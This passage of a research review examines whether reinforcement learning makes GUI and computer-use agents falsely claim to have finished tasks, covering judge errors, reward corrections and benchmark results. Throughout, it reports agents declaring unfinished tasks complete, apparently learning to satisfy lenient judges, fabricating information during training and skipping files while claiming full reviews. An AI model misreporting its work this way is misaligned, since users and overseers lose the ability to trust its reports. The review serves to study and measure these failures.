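An older experiment, from ZeroGUI (Yang et al., May 2025), directly tested which of a judge's errors matter more. Yang and colleagues hid the agent's messages from the judge and introduced voting. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model, examined all the screenshots four times, and the agent got a reward only if all four verdicts were positive.

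To find out what these choices did, Yang and colleagues labelled a sample of attempts by hand and measured the precision and recall of several versions of the judge. They then trained a separate agent with each version and tested it on OSWorld tasks involving Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and the video player VLC:

| Evidence and voting | Precision | Recall | Agent's success after training |
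|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's messages | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The agent's success rate after training rises with the judge's precision and falls with its recall. The messages made the judge accept more of the real successes but also many more failures, and the agent ended up worse. Voting had the opposite effects. This supports the researchers' view that false positives do more harm than false negatives, but the success rate differs by only 1.6 points from one version to the next, and repeated tests of one agent on the whole of OSWorld typically varied by about 1 point. I consider this moderate evidence, strengthened because both changes support the same conclusion.

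*OSReward*, a later comparison of many judges, found that their dominant error was accepting incomplete tasks as successes, and traced it to verdicts that follow the agent's text more than the screen. Training against such a judge would favour confident closing messages that claim completion, even when the task is unfinished.

Even with voting, nearly four in ten of the attempts that ZeroGUI's judge accepted were failures, but the agents still improved. UI-TARS-7B-DPO, an earlier model in the UI-TARS family, went from 17.7% to 20.2% on the full benchmark. Its gain was larger on feasible tasks alone, and Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident about infeasible ones. They measured the judge's precision on attempts by the untrained agent, so we can't tell from these figures whether the agent later learned to mislead the judge, as seems to have happened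 with CUAJudge.

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo's AI Lab, describes a similar experiment on a larger scale, in which a phone agent trained with GRPO on hundreds of real phones and emulators. The first judge assessed each attempt as a whole and could pass it for meeting any one of several conditions. The developers replaced this with a list of small conditions, such as whether a particular change was visible, and had each one checked against a specific screenshot. They required every condition to hold and judged each attempt five times instead of once. Success on the company's own benchmark rose from 72.52% to 77.42%.

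vivo AI Lab attributes the gain to a more consistent measurement of the same objective. That may be right, since a judge that gives the same attempt different verdicts on different passes adds noise to every group. But requiring all the conditions instead of any one of them also makes the judge stricter. Because the developers made all the changes together, the result can't separate fewer random errors from fewer false positives. The benchmark has 150 tasks, so 4.9 points is about seven tasks, and model judges score it as well, with people deciding the cases on which those judges disagree. An agent that had learned to satisfy model judges in general could do well on both.

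### Correcting the reward for known errors

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can also leave the judge alone and adjust the reward. Sumyk and Kosovan do this in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*. Let r be the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, and let f and m again be the fractions of failures that it accepts and of successes that it misses. The corrected reward is

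r′ = (r − f) / (1 − f − m)

Averaged over the judge's errors, r′ is 1 for a real success and 0 for a real failure if f and m are accurate and add up to less than 1.

The judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. On Linux, it accepted about 25% of the failures and rejected about 52% of the successes. With these error rates, the corrected reward is about +3.30 for an accepted attempt and about −1.12 for a rejected one. A real success is accepted 48% of the time, so its average reward is 0.48 × 3.30 − 0.52 × 1.12, which is 1 apart from rounding. A failure is accepted 25% of the time, so its average is 0.25 × 3.30 − 0.75 × 1.12, which is 0 apart from rounding.

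Sumyk and Kosovan estimated the error rates on 20 tasks for each of 42 applications per operating system and trained UI-TARS agents on the other 40. They used PPO, an older algorithm that learns to predict the reward and compares each attempt with the prediction instead of with a group. When each operating system had its own agent, the results were:

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge's raw verdicts | Corrected reward |
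|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction added an average of 5.1 points in this experiment, but only 1.6 points when a single agent was trained for all three systems. On OSWorld, where the judge was very unreliable, training on its uncorrected verdicts alone produced most of the improvement.

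It is not obvious why the correction should help, because it multiplies every reward by the same number and shifts it by the same amount. Every accepted attempt still gets one value and every rejected attempt a lower one. The judge's mistakes remain in the data, and a false claim that the judge accepted now gets a reward of +3.30 instead of 1.

Under GRPO, a correction of this kind cancels out, because the group normalisation removes any constant shift or change of scale, as it did with the equivalent penalties for false claims. In the earlier group with one accepted attempt out of eight, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or +3.30 and −1.12. Using different error rates for different tasks doesn't help, because all the attempts in a group share a task. To have any effect, the correction would have to treat attempts at the same task differently, for example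 by trusting the judge less when the final screenshot doesn't show the file the agent was supposed to change.

PPO doesn't necessarily remove the change in this way. Larger rewards can lead to larger updates, at least until the algorithm has learned to predict them. PPO also often discounts later rewards, which makes a negative reward smaller the longer a failed attempt lasts. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that multiplying and shifting the reward doesn't affect policy-gradient methods in expectation, but that the change of scale may matter in practice. Some of the 5.1 points could therefore come from the new scale and not from removing bias. A run that multiplied the raw verdicts by a constant, without estimating the error rates, would help separate the two.

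Judge errors still matter under GRPO even though this correction does not. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that they shrink the learning signal. On average, the advantage of a real success exceeds that of a real failure by

(1 − f − m) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. If a quarter of attempts succeed, a perfect judge gives a difference of about 2.31. With the error rates of the Linux judge, it drops to about 0.49, roughly a fifth as much.

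The formula also gives a possible explanation for ZeroGUI's results. If we assume that one in five of its attempts really succeeded, the judge that read the agent's messages would accept about 23% of failures, and the voting judge about 8%. The voting judge misses nearly twice as many successes, yet its difference in advantage is slightly larger, at 1.16 compared with 1.08. When a judge accepts fewer attempts, each accepted attempt stands out more from its group, which can make up for the missed successes. If one in ten attempts really succeeded, the difference in advantage would be about the same for both judges.

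*Rate or Fate?* and *Noise-corrected GRPO* agree on the direction of learning but differ on the final accuracy. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), accuracy keeps improving as long as f + m is less than 1, and errors mostly slow the improvement. If f + m is more than 1, training pushes the model towards wrong answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues) finds that errors also make the model settle at a strictly lower accuracy. Its analysis includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and when errors weaken the training signal, the penalty halts improvement sooner. Its method corrects the update as well as the reward, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 points on code. Neither analysis involved GUI agents.

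More importantly, both analyses treat all failures at a task as equally likely to fool the judge. An agent that trains against a judge can change which failures it produces, so an error rate measured beforehand may not last, a risk that Sumyk and Kosovan mention. In the made-up example above, f + m rises from about 0.41, which looks safe, to about 0.99, where the judge's verdict is almost worthless. Measuring the rates again during training would at least reveal such a change. WebRL, a method for training web agents that Hu and colleagues describe, goes further and trains the judge on attempts by the current agent.

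### From accepted failures to false claims

SeekJudge's reward directly penalizes some false claims. The judge gives every step one of nine labels, and the label for claiming completion of an incomplete task scores −0.15. The reward adds twice the average step score to the score for the whole attempt, so one such claim in a 15-step attempt lowers the reward by 0.02. GRPO would enlarge even this small difference in a group whose attempts were otherwise equal, but scores for the whole attempt usually vary by more than 0.02.

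The label also covers only failures in which the agent left something out. If a wrong click ruined the document, the click gets the −0.15 and the closing claim does not get the label. On Impress with UI-TARS, adding the step scores raised held-out success from 33.6% to 38.8%. However, Wan and colleagues added all nine labels together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of this one. They also measured success, not how often agents made false claims.

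The double-scored runs have the same limitation, because they count attempts that the judge accepts and the rules reject, regardless of what the agent declared at the end. Suppose that 50 of 100 attempts fail both before and after training. Before training, all 50 end in DONE, and the judge accepts five of them. After training, 30 end in DONE and 20 run out of steps, but the judge accepts 25 of the 50. The unconfirmed part of the pass rate has grown by 20 points, while false claims have fallen from 50 to 30. The opposite can also happen if the judge rejects most of the new false claims.

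The problem is clearest for the agents trained on OSWorld's rules. Their unconfirmed rise is zero by construction, because the same rules provide both the reward and the check. Yet on Qwen3-VL-8B, more than four in ten of their training attempts failed, and any of those failures could have ended with a false DONE. To count the false claims, the researchers would only have needed to record each attempt's final action or message alongside the two verdicts they already had.

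## How agents fail before and after reinforcement learning

Agents seem to stop in the wrong place less often after reinforcement learning than after imitation training alone. Two studies from 2024 found this by sorting the failures of both kinds of agent into types. However, neither counted false completion claims separately, and these could make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

### Two breakdowns from 2024

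*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train a phone agent on simple Android tasks, such as looking up a restaurant's menu or searching for a product on a shop's website. The training started from AutoUI, an agent that had learned from human demonstrations, and raised its success rate on the shopping tests from 17.7% to 67.2%.

Annotators then sorted each agent's failures into six types, two of which involve stopping. One, "stops at wrong but relevant page", covers cases such as an agent that finds a MacBook on costco.com when the user asked for ebay.com, and assumes the task is complete. The other, "quit or press HOME early", covers both agents that end the attempt too soon and agents that return to the home screen to start again. Bai and colleagues merged the two types in their main chart as "arriving at wrong goal". This merged category is broader than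 false claims, because starting again is not a claim of success.

All the types of failure became less common with reinforcement learning, and failure to recover from mistakes fell most consistently. The paper gives the sizes of these declines only in bar charts and doesn't give the number of attempts the annotators read.

The setup also gave the agent an unusual reason not to stop. A model judge checked the screen after every action and ended the attempt with a reward of 1 as soon as the task appeared complete, so a successful agent never had to declare that it was done. Declaring the task finished before then would earn nothing, while continuing might still earn the full reward. Training under these rules would likely reduce early stopping, so the result is weak evidence about agents that must choose DONE to receive a reward.

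*WebRL* (2024) compares several ways of training Llama 3.1-8B on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 test tasks on websites that include a forum and a shop. The model succeeded on 20.6% of the tasks after imitation training and 42.4% after WebRL's reinforcement learning. The failure types were failing to recover, getting stuck midway, stopping at the wrong page and never making a reasonable attempt.

The agent trained with WebRL had the lowest rate of stopping at the wrong page, which the researchers attribute to a better understanding of which page a task requires. The rates again appear only in a chart, and in the accompanying discussion the researchers don't say who sorted the failures or how many were read. "Stop at wrong page" is closer to a false claim than the merged category in DigiRL, but it would exclude an agent that stops on the right page and reports the wrong number. It could also include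 an agent that stops and admits it found nothing.

Both studies found that agents got stuck less often after reinforcement learning. Imitation-trained agents in WebRL tended to repeat "Scroll Down" without making progress. In DigiRL, one such agent accidentally turned on voice input while looking up a menu and stayed there until its steps ran out. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) describes a similar improvement in its case studies, where a trained agent got a "Page not found" error, used the search box instead and completed its task.

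An agent stuck in a loop usually runs out of steps without claiming to have completed the task. If training teaches it to escape the loop, it has more chances to finish, but also to reach the wrong screen and declare success there.

### How fewer failures can hide more false claims

WebRL's success rates correspond to 34 and 70 successes in 165 attempts. The table uses these real totals but divides the failures in a made-up way:

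| | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, all declared finished | 34 | 70 |
| False completion claims | 40 | 36 |
| Failures without a claim | 91 | 59 |
| False claims as a share of all attempts | 24% | 22% |
| False claims as a share of failures | 31% | 38% |
| False claims as a share of declared completions | 54% | 34% |

Both kinds of failure became less common, but false claims fell by only 10% while failures overall fell by 27%, so false claims made up a larger share of the remaining failures. On DigiRL's shopping tasks, failures fell by about 60%. False claims would have needed to fall by more than that to become a smaller share, and the finding that every type of failure declined doesn't show whether they did.

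Suppose false claims in the example had instead risen from 40 to 50, with the same number of successes. Users would receive more false reports, but the share of declared completions that were false would still fall from 54% to 42%. Whether reinforcement learning made false claims worse would then depend on which of these measures one cares about.

### Later reports sort failures by cause

More recent papers are less useful for this comparison because they tend to classify what went wrong rather than how the attempt ended. In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained desktop agents that combine clicking with direct commands to programs. One of their models' success rate on OSWorld rose from 31.9% after imitation to 45.8% after two phases of reinforcement learning, with another round of imitation between them.

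Lai and colleagues attribute 34.4% of the final agent's errors to coordinating several applications, 25.8% to vision, 14.2% to "illusion" and the rest to other causes. "Illusion" might mean that the agent treated a failed action as successful, which could easily lead to a false claim of completion. But the paper doesn't define the term, give a breakdown for the imitation-trained version, or report who sorted the errors or how many there were.

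Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe their method more clearly in *OpenWebRL*. They trained agents on live websites and read 100 failed attempts themselves. They attributed 51 to access problems such as CAPTCHAs, 27 to faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, 13 to misclicks and similar errors, and 9 to unclear tasks or mistakes by the judge. They pooled attempts from several checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), so the breakdown can't show whether the causes of failure changed over time.

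It also has no category for false claims. An agent that overlooked one of a shopper's requirements probably declared success, but an agent blocked by a CAPTCHA might have reported the problem, made up an answer or run out of steps.

In one attempt in the paper, the agent was asked to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. It searched a health website whose location was set to Quincy, Washington, filtered the results by rating and declared the task done at the fourth step. It reported a dentist 0.2 miles away, but that was the distance from Quincy. In a breakdown by cause, this might be classed as a reasoning error, with no record that the agent had also falsely told the user it was finished.

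Unlike DigiRL, OpenWebRL rewards only attempts that the agent ends by choosing "done". An attempt that runs out of steps gets 0 without being judged. The agent has no FAIL action, so it can admit failure only in the text of its final answer. During the first 80 rounds of reinforcement learning, the average attempt shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9. The fully trained agent succeeded on 67.0% of one set of difficult web tasks, compared with 47.0% after imitation, so it learned, at least in part, to finish tasks properly.

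The agent also mentioned obstacles such as CAPTCHAs or denied access more often, in 23.7% of steps, up from 14.2%. This could make honest reports more likely, but the researchers did not count how often the agent told the user about the obstacles.

Another experiment in OpenWebRL comes closer to showing that reinforcement learning can strengthen false claims. When Qwen3-VL-8B replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, training rewards were higher but success in evaluation was substantially lower. The judge scored only attempts that ended in "done" with an answer, so every failure it wrongly rewarded had ended with the agent declaring the task done. SeekJudge, by contrast, did not separate the failures in its double-scored runs by how they ended. Still, Yang, Wu and colleagues did not report how many false claims the agent made at each stage, and a lenient judge would give higher rewards even if the agent's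 behaviour stayed the same.

### Failed attempts that become shorter

Gu and colleagues describe two clear false claims that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking made before they applied their own reinforcement learning to it. The task was to change the image editor GIMP's theme from dark to light. In one attempt, the agent opened the preferences, clicked "Theme" and immediately chose DONE, without selecting the light theme. In the other, it clicked "Theme" again, pressed OK and then chose DONE. A trained version selected the light theme, confirmed it and finished correctly in six steps.

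The researchers chose these attempts as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common such claims were. But the attempts show that agents can make premature completion claims without reinforcement learning on these tasks, and that a trained agent can avoid one.

The step counts tell us more about what changed. Gu and colleagues compared the original model with two trained versions on 93 OSWorld tasks that all three failed. REAL learned only from which attempts succeeded, while LACL-GUI also took their length into account. The limit was 50 steps, and the table gives the average number used:

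| Tasks that all three versions failed | Original model | REAL | LACL-GUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 93 tasks | 36.1 | 29.9 | 26.7 |
| GIMP | 33.8 | 25.0 | 5.2 |
| Thunderbird | 50.0 | 27.8 | 26.8 |
| VS Code | 36.9 | 16.6 | 25.1 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 37.8 | 42.7 | 46.7 |

Unless there is a technical fault, an attempt ends before 50 steps only when the agent decides to stop. The original model always used all 50 steps on the Thunderbird tasks. Both trained versions stopped some of these attempts early but still didn't complete the tasks. This looks like the change from running out of steps to stopping in the wrong state, but the averages don't show whether the agent ended with DONE or FAIL.

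For the full set, the averages imply a minimum number of early stops. If n of the 93 attempts used all 50 steps and each of the others used at least one, the total number of steps is at least 50n + (93 − n). The original model took about 3,354 steps in total, so n is at most 66, and at least 27 attempts ended early. The same calculation gives a minimum of 39 for REAL and 45 for LACL-GUI. These are only lower bounds, so the actual number of early stops may have risen by more or less than the minimums did, or even fallen.

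All three versions were tested on the same tasks, which makes this comparison fairer than comparing all failures before and after training. The pattern also appears with REAL, so a preference for short attempts can't fully explain it. But the averages cover only about five GIMP tasks and about four Thunderbird tasks, and failed attempts in Writer became longer.

Training discarded groups in which every attempt failed, so many of these 93 tasks probably contributed little to it. The agent may have learned to finish quickly with DONE on tasks where doing so succeeded, and then done the same on these. It may also have become faster at following a wrong plan to its end.

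### The experiment that would settle it

None of these papers reports the rate of false completion claims for the same agent before and after reinforcement learning. To measure the change, researchers could train one base model by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, saving a checkpoint after imitation and at regular intervals during reinforcement learning. They would run the base model and every checkpoint on the same held-out tasks with the same step limit.

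The software would record each attempt's final action and message, and a rule-based checker that had no role in training would inspect the resulting state. The agent would also need a way to report that it was stuck on a feasible task. Otherwise, the experiment could count an agent as dishonest when it had no way to report the truth.

The comparison should include the base model because imitation could itself raise the rate of false completion claims. OpenWebRL's demonstrations were the shortest successful attempts at their tasks, so they taught the agent to finish quickly and contained no honest reports of failure. The comparison should also include a control agent that keeps imitating its own successes for as long as the other agent does reinforcement learning. DigiRL and OpenWebRL both included such a control, but used it to compare success rates.

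The reinforcement learning would need at least two versions, one in which rules determine the reward and one in which a model judge does. If false claims increased only with the judge, that would suggest the judge's errors were the cause. An increase in both versions would suggest that even correctly rewarding success can encourage false claims.

Detecting a small change in the false-claim rate between two checkpoints requires many attempts. With a rate near 24% and one attempt at each of 165 tasks, the difference between checkpoints has a standard error of about 4.7 points if the attempts are independent. The two-point fall in the made-up example would be too small to detect. Eight attempts at each of 360 tasks would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points under the same assumption, though repeated attempts at one task are not fully independent.

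A smaller test could use recorded screens. Researchers would collect unfinished attempts, such as the one with GIMP's preferences open and the dark theme still selected, and measure how likely each checkpoint is to choose DONE next. Every checkpoint would see the same history and screen, so differences in the results could not come from the trained agent reaching different screens. Researchers would also need to include some finished attempts, because otherwise an agent that never chose DONE would get a perfect score.

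Failure labels also need care. *RMSWeb* (2026) sorts a web agent's failures after imitation learning to decide what the agent should practise in reinforcement learning, and describes its categories as heuristic and partly dependent on a language model. Such categories may be good enough for choosing practice examples, but a study of false claims can take how each run ended directly from the log and needs human readers mainly for ambiguous final messages.

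Some of the data needed may already exist. OpenWebRL's software records why each attempt ended, and its main training run produced about 54,000 attempts. The judge also evaluated those that ended in "done" with an answer. Researchers could get a first estimate of how the rate of false claims changed by counting the attempts the judge rejected at each stage of training, leaving out those whose final messages admit failure. The judge's mistakes would affect this estimate.

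## How often agents declare unfinished tasks finished

When recent GUI agents fail a task, they usually declare it finished anyway. In one test on ordinary desktop tasks, 90% of failures ended this way, and about one in five declared completions was false. Such rates come from testing fully trained models whose training is largely undisclosed. Anthropic, for example, says it used reinforcement learning on its Claude 5 models but describes the training only in general terms. The false claims could come from imitation, from reinforcement learning or from the software and instructions around the model, so these rates can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

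### Ordinary desktop tasks

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus on 361 OSWorld tasks. The agent has three parts, which all use the same model. The first checks whether the task is feasible, without changing anything. The second writes a plan, and the third, the executor, operates the screen for up to 100 steps. The executor can end an attempt by declaring success or failure.

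The agent succeeded on 290 tasks and failed 71. It declared success in 64 of the failures, six others ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. In about 9,100 calls to the model, the executor never declared failure. It declared success correctly 267 times, so the 64 false claims amount to:

- 18% of all 361 attempts
- 90% of the 71 failures
- 19% of the 331 declared completions

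The feasibility check correctly refused 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks. That left the executor with 341 tasks, of which it completed 270, or 79%. When it declared success, it was right 81% of the time, so its declaration should barely have changed a user's confidence that the task was done.

In some failed attempts, the agent clearly noticed trouble. In one it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then chose the action that declares success. Kumar and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning for phrases such as "not working" and "going in circles", and found at least one in 83% of failures but also in 45% of successes. Failed attempts were 2.4 times as long, which gave the agent more chances to write such a phrase. The phrases show that the agent ran into difficulty, but not that it still believed at the end that the task was unfinished. Kumar and colleagues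 found no evidence of strategic deception, although 61 of the 64 false claims mentioned no obstacle.

Kumar and colleagues also ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, on the same tasks. It completed 32.1% of them, and only 44.9% of its completion claims were correct. Even if it declared all of its roughly 116 successes finished, it made at most about 142 false claims, equal to 39% of all attempts and 58% of failures. Its failures were therefore less likely than the stronger agent's to end in a false claim, probably because it ran out of steps more often, even though its claims were much less reliable.

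### Websites that misbehave

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* describes BreakingWeb, a benchmark that measures how agents cope with problems found on real websites, such as lost requests, slow loading and errors. It has 519 pairs of tasks on seven imitation websites, with subjects ranging from email and shopping to share trading and healthcare. The agent attempts each task once on the normal site and once after a controlled change, with the same instruction and test of success.

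The changes are repeatable, and a competent user can notice and work around them. In one shopping task, the agent must add the cheapest item in the electronics category, a charging cable, to the cart. The changed site adds three nearly identical cables at the same price. It also ignores the first two attempts to add anything to the cart but reports that they worked. A shopper who opened the cart would see that it was empty and could try again.

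The agent passes only if the site's stored data shows every required change and no unwanted ones. If the task is to mark five emails as read, the agent fails if it marks only four of them or also marks a sixth.

Six of the agents read the page as a text listing of its buttons, links and fields. Three others used some of the same models but saw only screenshots. Every attempt had a 40-action limit and a time limit that depended on the model.

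| Agent | Success, normal site | Success, changed site | Changed-site attempts declared finished that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading page text** | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |
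| **Seeing only screenshots** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7% | 15.8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 13.1% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.2% | 5.6% | 94% |

The Gemini and GPT agents that read page text declared 99% to 100% of their attempts on changed sites finished. When an agent always declares success, the declaration doesn't help the user tell whether the task is finished. Gemini 3.1 Pro had completed the task in 46% of the attempts it declared finished, almost the same as its overall success rate of 44.5%.

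The two Claude agents that read page text declared only about 65% of attempts finished. Many of their attempts may have run out of time, so the low rate is not clear evidence of caution. These agents were by far the slowest, with median times of 498 seconds for Opus and 692 for Sonnet, against time limits of 600 to 1,200 seconds.

The screenshot-only agents declared 38% to 51% of attempts finished, and most of these claims were false. They made fewer false claims than the text-reading agents, partly because they reached the end of a task less often. Two of them failed mostly by repeating the same action without making progress.

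### What counts as a "belief failure"

BreakingWeb calls an attempt a "belief failure" if it ends with the agent's completion action although at least one required change is missing. For the six text-reading agents, 75% of the classified failures were belief failures. In another 18%, the agent made the required changes but also altered something it shouldn't have, then ended with the same action. In the remaining 7%, the agent never took a completion action.

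The 75% figure excludes 250 failed attempts that the researchers' rules could not classify, most of which ended without a completion action. Including them lowers the figure to 66% of all 2,091 failures. If the attempts that damaged other data also count, the agent declared the task finished in 82% of failures.

An attempt can count as a belief failure even if the agent never explicitly claims success. Agents end an attempt by sending the user a message, so an attempt that ended with "I could not submit the return" might be counted. The researchers searched each agent's final reasoning for words such as "saved", "submitted" and "confirmed", and found at least one in about 82% of the text-reading agents' belief failures. This suggests that most of those failures were real claims of success, but the search is crude, since it would also match "the form was not submitted".

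The researchers designed the changes to be hard, so the rates don't describe everyday use. On the normal sites, which are easier, an agent's failure rate is the upper limit on its rate of false claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 28% of the normal-site tasks, so it made false claims in at most 28% of those attempts, compared with about 54% on the changed sites. For GPT-5.4 mini, the upper limit on the normal sites is 67%.

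### A confirmation for something that never happened

One group of changes makes the website falsely report success. When the agent submits a form, the website returns the standard code for a successful request, sometimes with a green "Saved" banner, but stores nothing. After a set number of these false confirmations, requests go through normally. The user can reopen the relevant page, notice the problem and try again.

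In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. It submitted the return, received a forged confirmation and declared the task finished at step five without checking the order's status. It had completed the same task on the normal site.

The six text-reading agents made 504 attempts with forged confirmations and failed 70% of them, with failure rates ranging from 62% for the best agent to 94% for GPT-5.4 mini. That is only slightly higher than their 67% failure rate across all changed-site attempts. Compared with the normal site, however, success fell by 51.5 percentage points on tasks whose only change was a silent failure of this kind, and by 4.8 points on tasks whose only change was added decoys. The researchers did not assign the changes to tasks at random, so part of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

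Every agent had instructions to verify that the task was complete before sending its final message. This general instruction was clearly not enough to prevent false claims of completion, even though reopening a page to check would usually take only an action or two.

The researchers also recorded people doing 140 of the tasks. People's success rate fell from 76.4% on the normal sites to 66.4% on the changed ones on their first attempt, and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they immediately repeated the task. The text-reading agents' success rates fell by 17.9 to 27.6 percentage points over the full set of tasks, which the researchers describe as three to five times the drop for people.

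That ratio uses people's second attempts, but the agents had only one attempt. The agents' drop was about two to three times as large as the drop on people's first attempts. People failed a third of the changed tasks the first time, so the changes were not trivial for them. The comparison covers success, time and the number of actions, but not how often people wrongly believed they had finished.

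### When the checker is wrong

An agent's claim to have finished a task is counted as false when the task is scored as failed, so the count depends on the scoring being correct. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 published attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 attempts the agent had done the task but the checker did not detect it, and in seven the task was broken.

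In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker rejected its answer. One OSWorld task asked the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. The error rate ranged from 21.7% on WebArena to zero in 24 attempts on WorkArena, which checks records in a business database. BreakingWeb also checks stored records, which may make its verdicts more reliable than most, but 24 attempts on WorkArena are too few to establish that.

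A checker that misses a success nearly always creates an apparent false claim, because an agent that has done the task will usually say so. On OSWorld, Dong and colleagues found that the agent had really succeeded in 8 of 57 supposed failures, or 14%. If the same share applied to the 71 failures of the agent that Kumar and colleagues tested, about ten would be successes. Assuming that the agent declared all ten finished, the numbers would change as follows:

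| Measure | As reported | After removing ten mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts | 64 of 361 (18%) | 54 of 361 (15%) |
| Share of failures | 64 of 71 (90%) | 54 of 61 (89%) |
| Share of declared completions | 64 of 331 (19%) | 54 of 331 (16%) |

The share of failures hardly changes because the same ten attempts drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. The other two measures fall by about a sixth.

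A broken task has a different effect, because an agent that honestly reports the problem may be scored as having failed.

Script errors probably matter more for better agents. A script that rejects a valid solution makes a strong agent's success look like a false claim, but it doesn't affect the result of an agent that would have failed the task anyway. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a judge that explores the computer to check an agent's work. The judge accepted 28 OSWorld attempts that the official scripts had failed, and the scripts were wrong in about 18 of them. Script errors should be more common in this group than among failures in general, because it includes only attempts on which the judge and the scripts disagreed.

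Deciding which verdicts are wrong is difficult. Dong and colleagues had two language models and two groups of people check them, and on the 104 attempts that all four reviewed, the reviewers' estimates of the error rate ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Dong and colleagues included only verdicts of failure. A script that wrongly passes an attempt leaves a false claim uncounted, so correcting both kinds of error could raise or lower the totals.

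### What the agents got wrong

Among the 122 failures that Dong and colleagues confirmed, 39.3% involved verification or feedback, 35.2% involved planning, and 13.9% involved carrying out an action. In 36 of the 48 verification or feedback failures, the agent repeated an action that did nothing, rather than falsely claiming to have finished. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Only eight of the 48 were premature stops, and the other four were missed or mistaken checks.

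Dong and colleagues classified each failure by its earliest decisive mistake, not by how the attempt ended, so more than 12 of the 122 failures may have ended in false claims.

*DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, examines attempts that agents declared complete but that failed the final check. For each of the five agents tested, 40.9% to 58.0% of these attempts produced something real, such as a file or a scheduled task, but with the wrong contents or settings. The agents often checked that a file existed without opening it. In other cases they put a correct result on the wrong device or in the wrong folder.

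*Are We There Yet?* describes an agent asked to save a Word document as a PDF that opened the export menu and selected PDF, but never pressed the final Save button. Checking that the exported file existed would have caught this mistake, but not the wrong contents that were common in *DevicesWorld*.

### What Anthropic reports about Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5

Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic includes a score for false completion claims in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, which are the reports it publishes when it releases a model. The available findings are mostly about honesty in general, not about honesty in GUI tasks.

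Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model discloses bad or lazy work substantially more often than earlier models. On every other measure of misleading users, it did at least as well as recent Claude models. These comparisons don't show how often users should expect a false report. Some outside testers also complained that the model did less than they had asked, for example by not fully completing their instructions.

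Anthropic used other models to summarise more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts and found a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, or gave a different answer from the one it had reached in its reasoning.

According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reviewed tens of thousands of transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning and saw a clear increase in fabricated information, especially when a task did not contain enough information to be solved. One would expect this if the reward favoured any answer over an admission that the task couldn't be done, but the review covers training tasks in general and doesn't isolate the reward as the cause. In tests of the finished model, Sonnet 5 hallucinated less than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

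The two cards also describe tests of computer use, but these tests measure task success, responses to malicious requests and resistance to hidden instructions planted by attackers, so they can't be used to work out a separate rate of false completion claims for computer use.

Smyth and colleagues report rates for these models, but for file reviews rather than GUI tasks. They asked agents to review every file in a folder, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service, and checked the logs to see which files the agents had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had read even one distinctive line of it.

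Sonnet 5 missed at least one file in 75 of 100 reviews and explicitly claimed a complete review in 48 of those 75. Opus 5 missed files in 61 reviews and made the false claim in 36. Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, missed files in 53 and made the false claim in 39, so it finished more reviews than Opus 5 but was more likely to claim completeness when it hadn't finished. Agents from other companies also made false claims. GPT-5.6-sol, for example, missed files in 59 reviews and made a false claim in 34.

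Counting only explicit false claims can understate the problem. Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed completion in only eight of 82 incomplete reviews, but in another 54 it didn't mention that it had skipped anything, so a user would probably have assumed that the review was complete.

### Robots and office work

Tests outside GUI use provide some evidence about newer models. *CodeActionBench* (2026) has models control a robot by writing code and then report whether they succeeded. GPT-6 Astra ended 72 of its 75 attempts with a report, compared with 63 or 54 for Claude Opus 5, depending on the software used to run it. Astra also ended with a correct assessment more often, including when it had failed.

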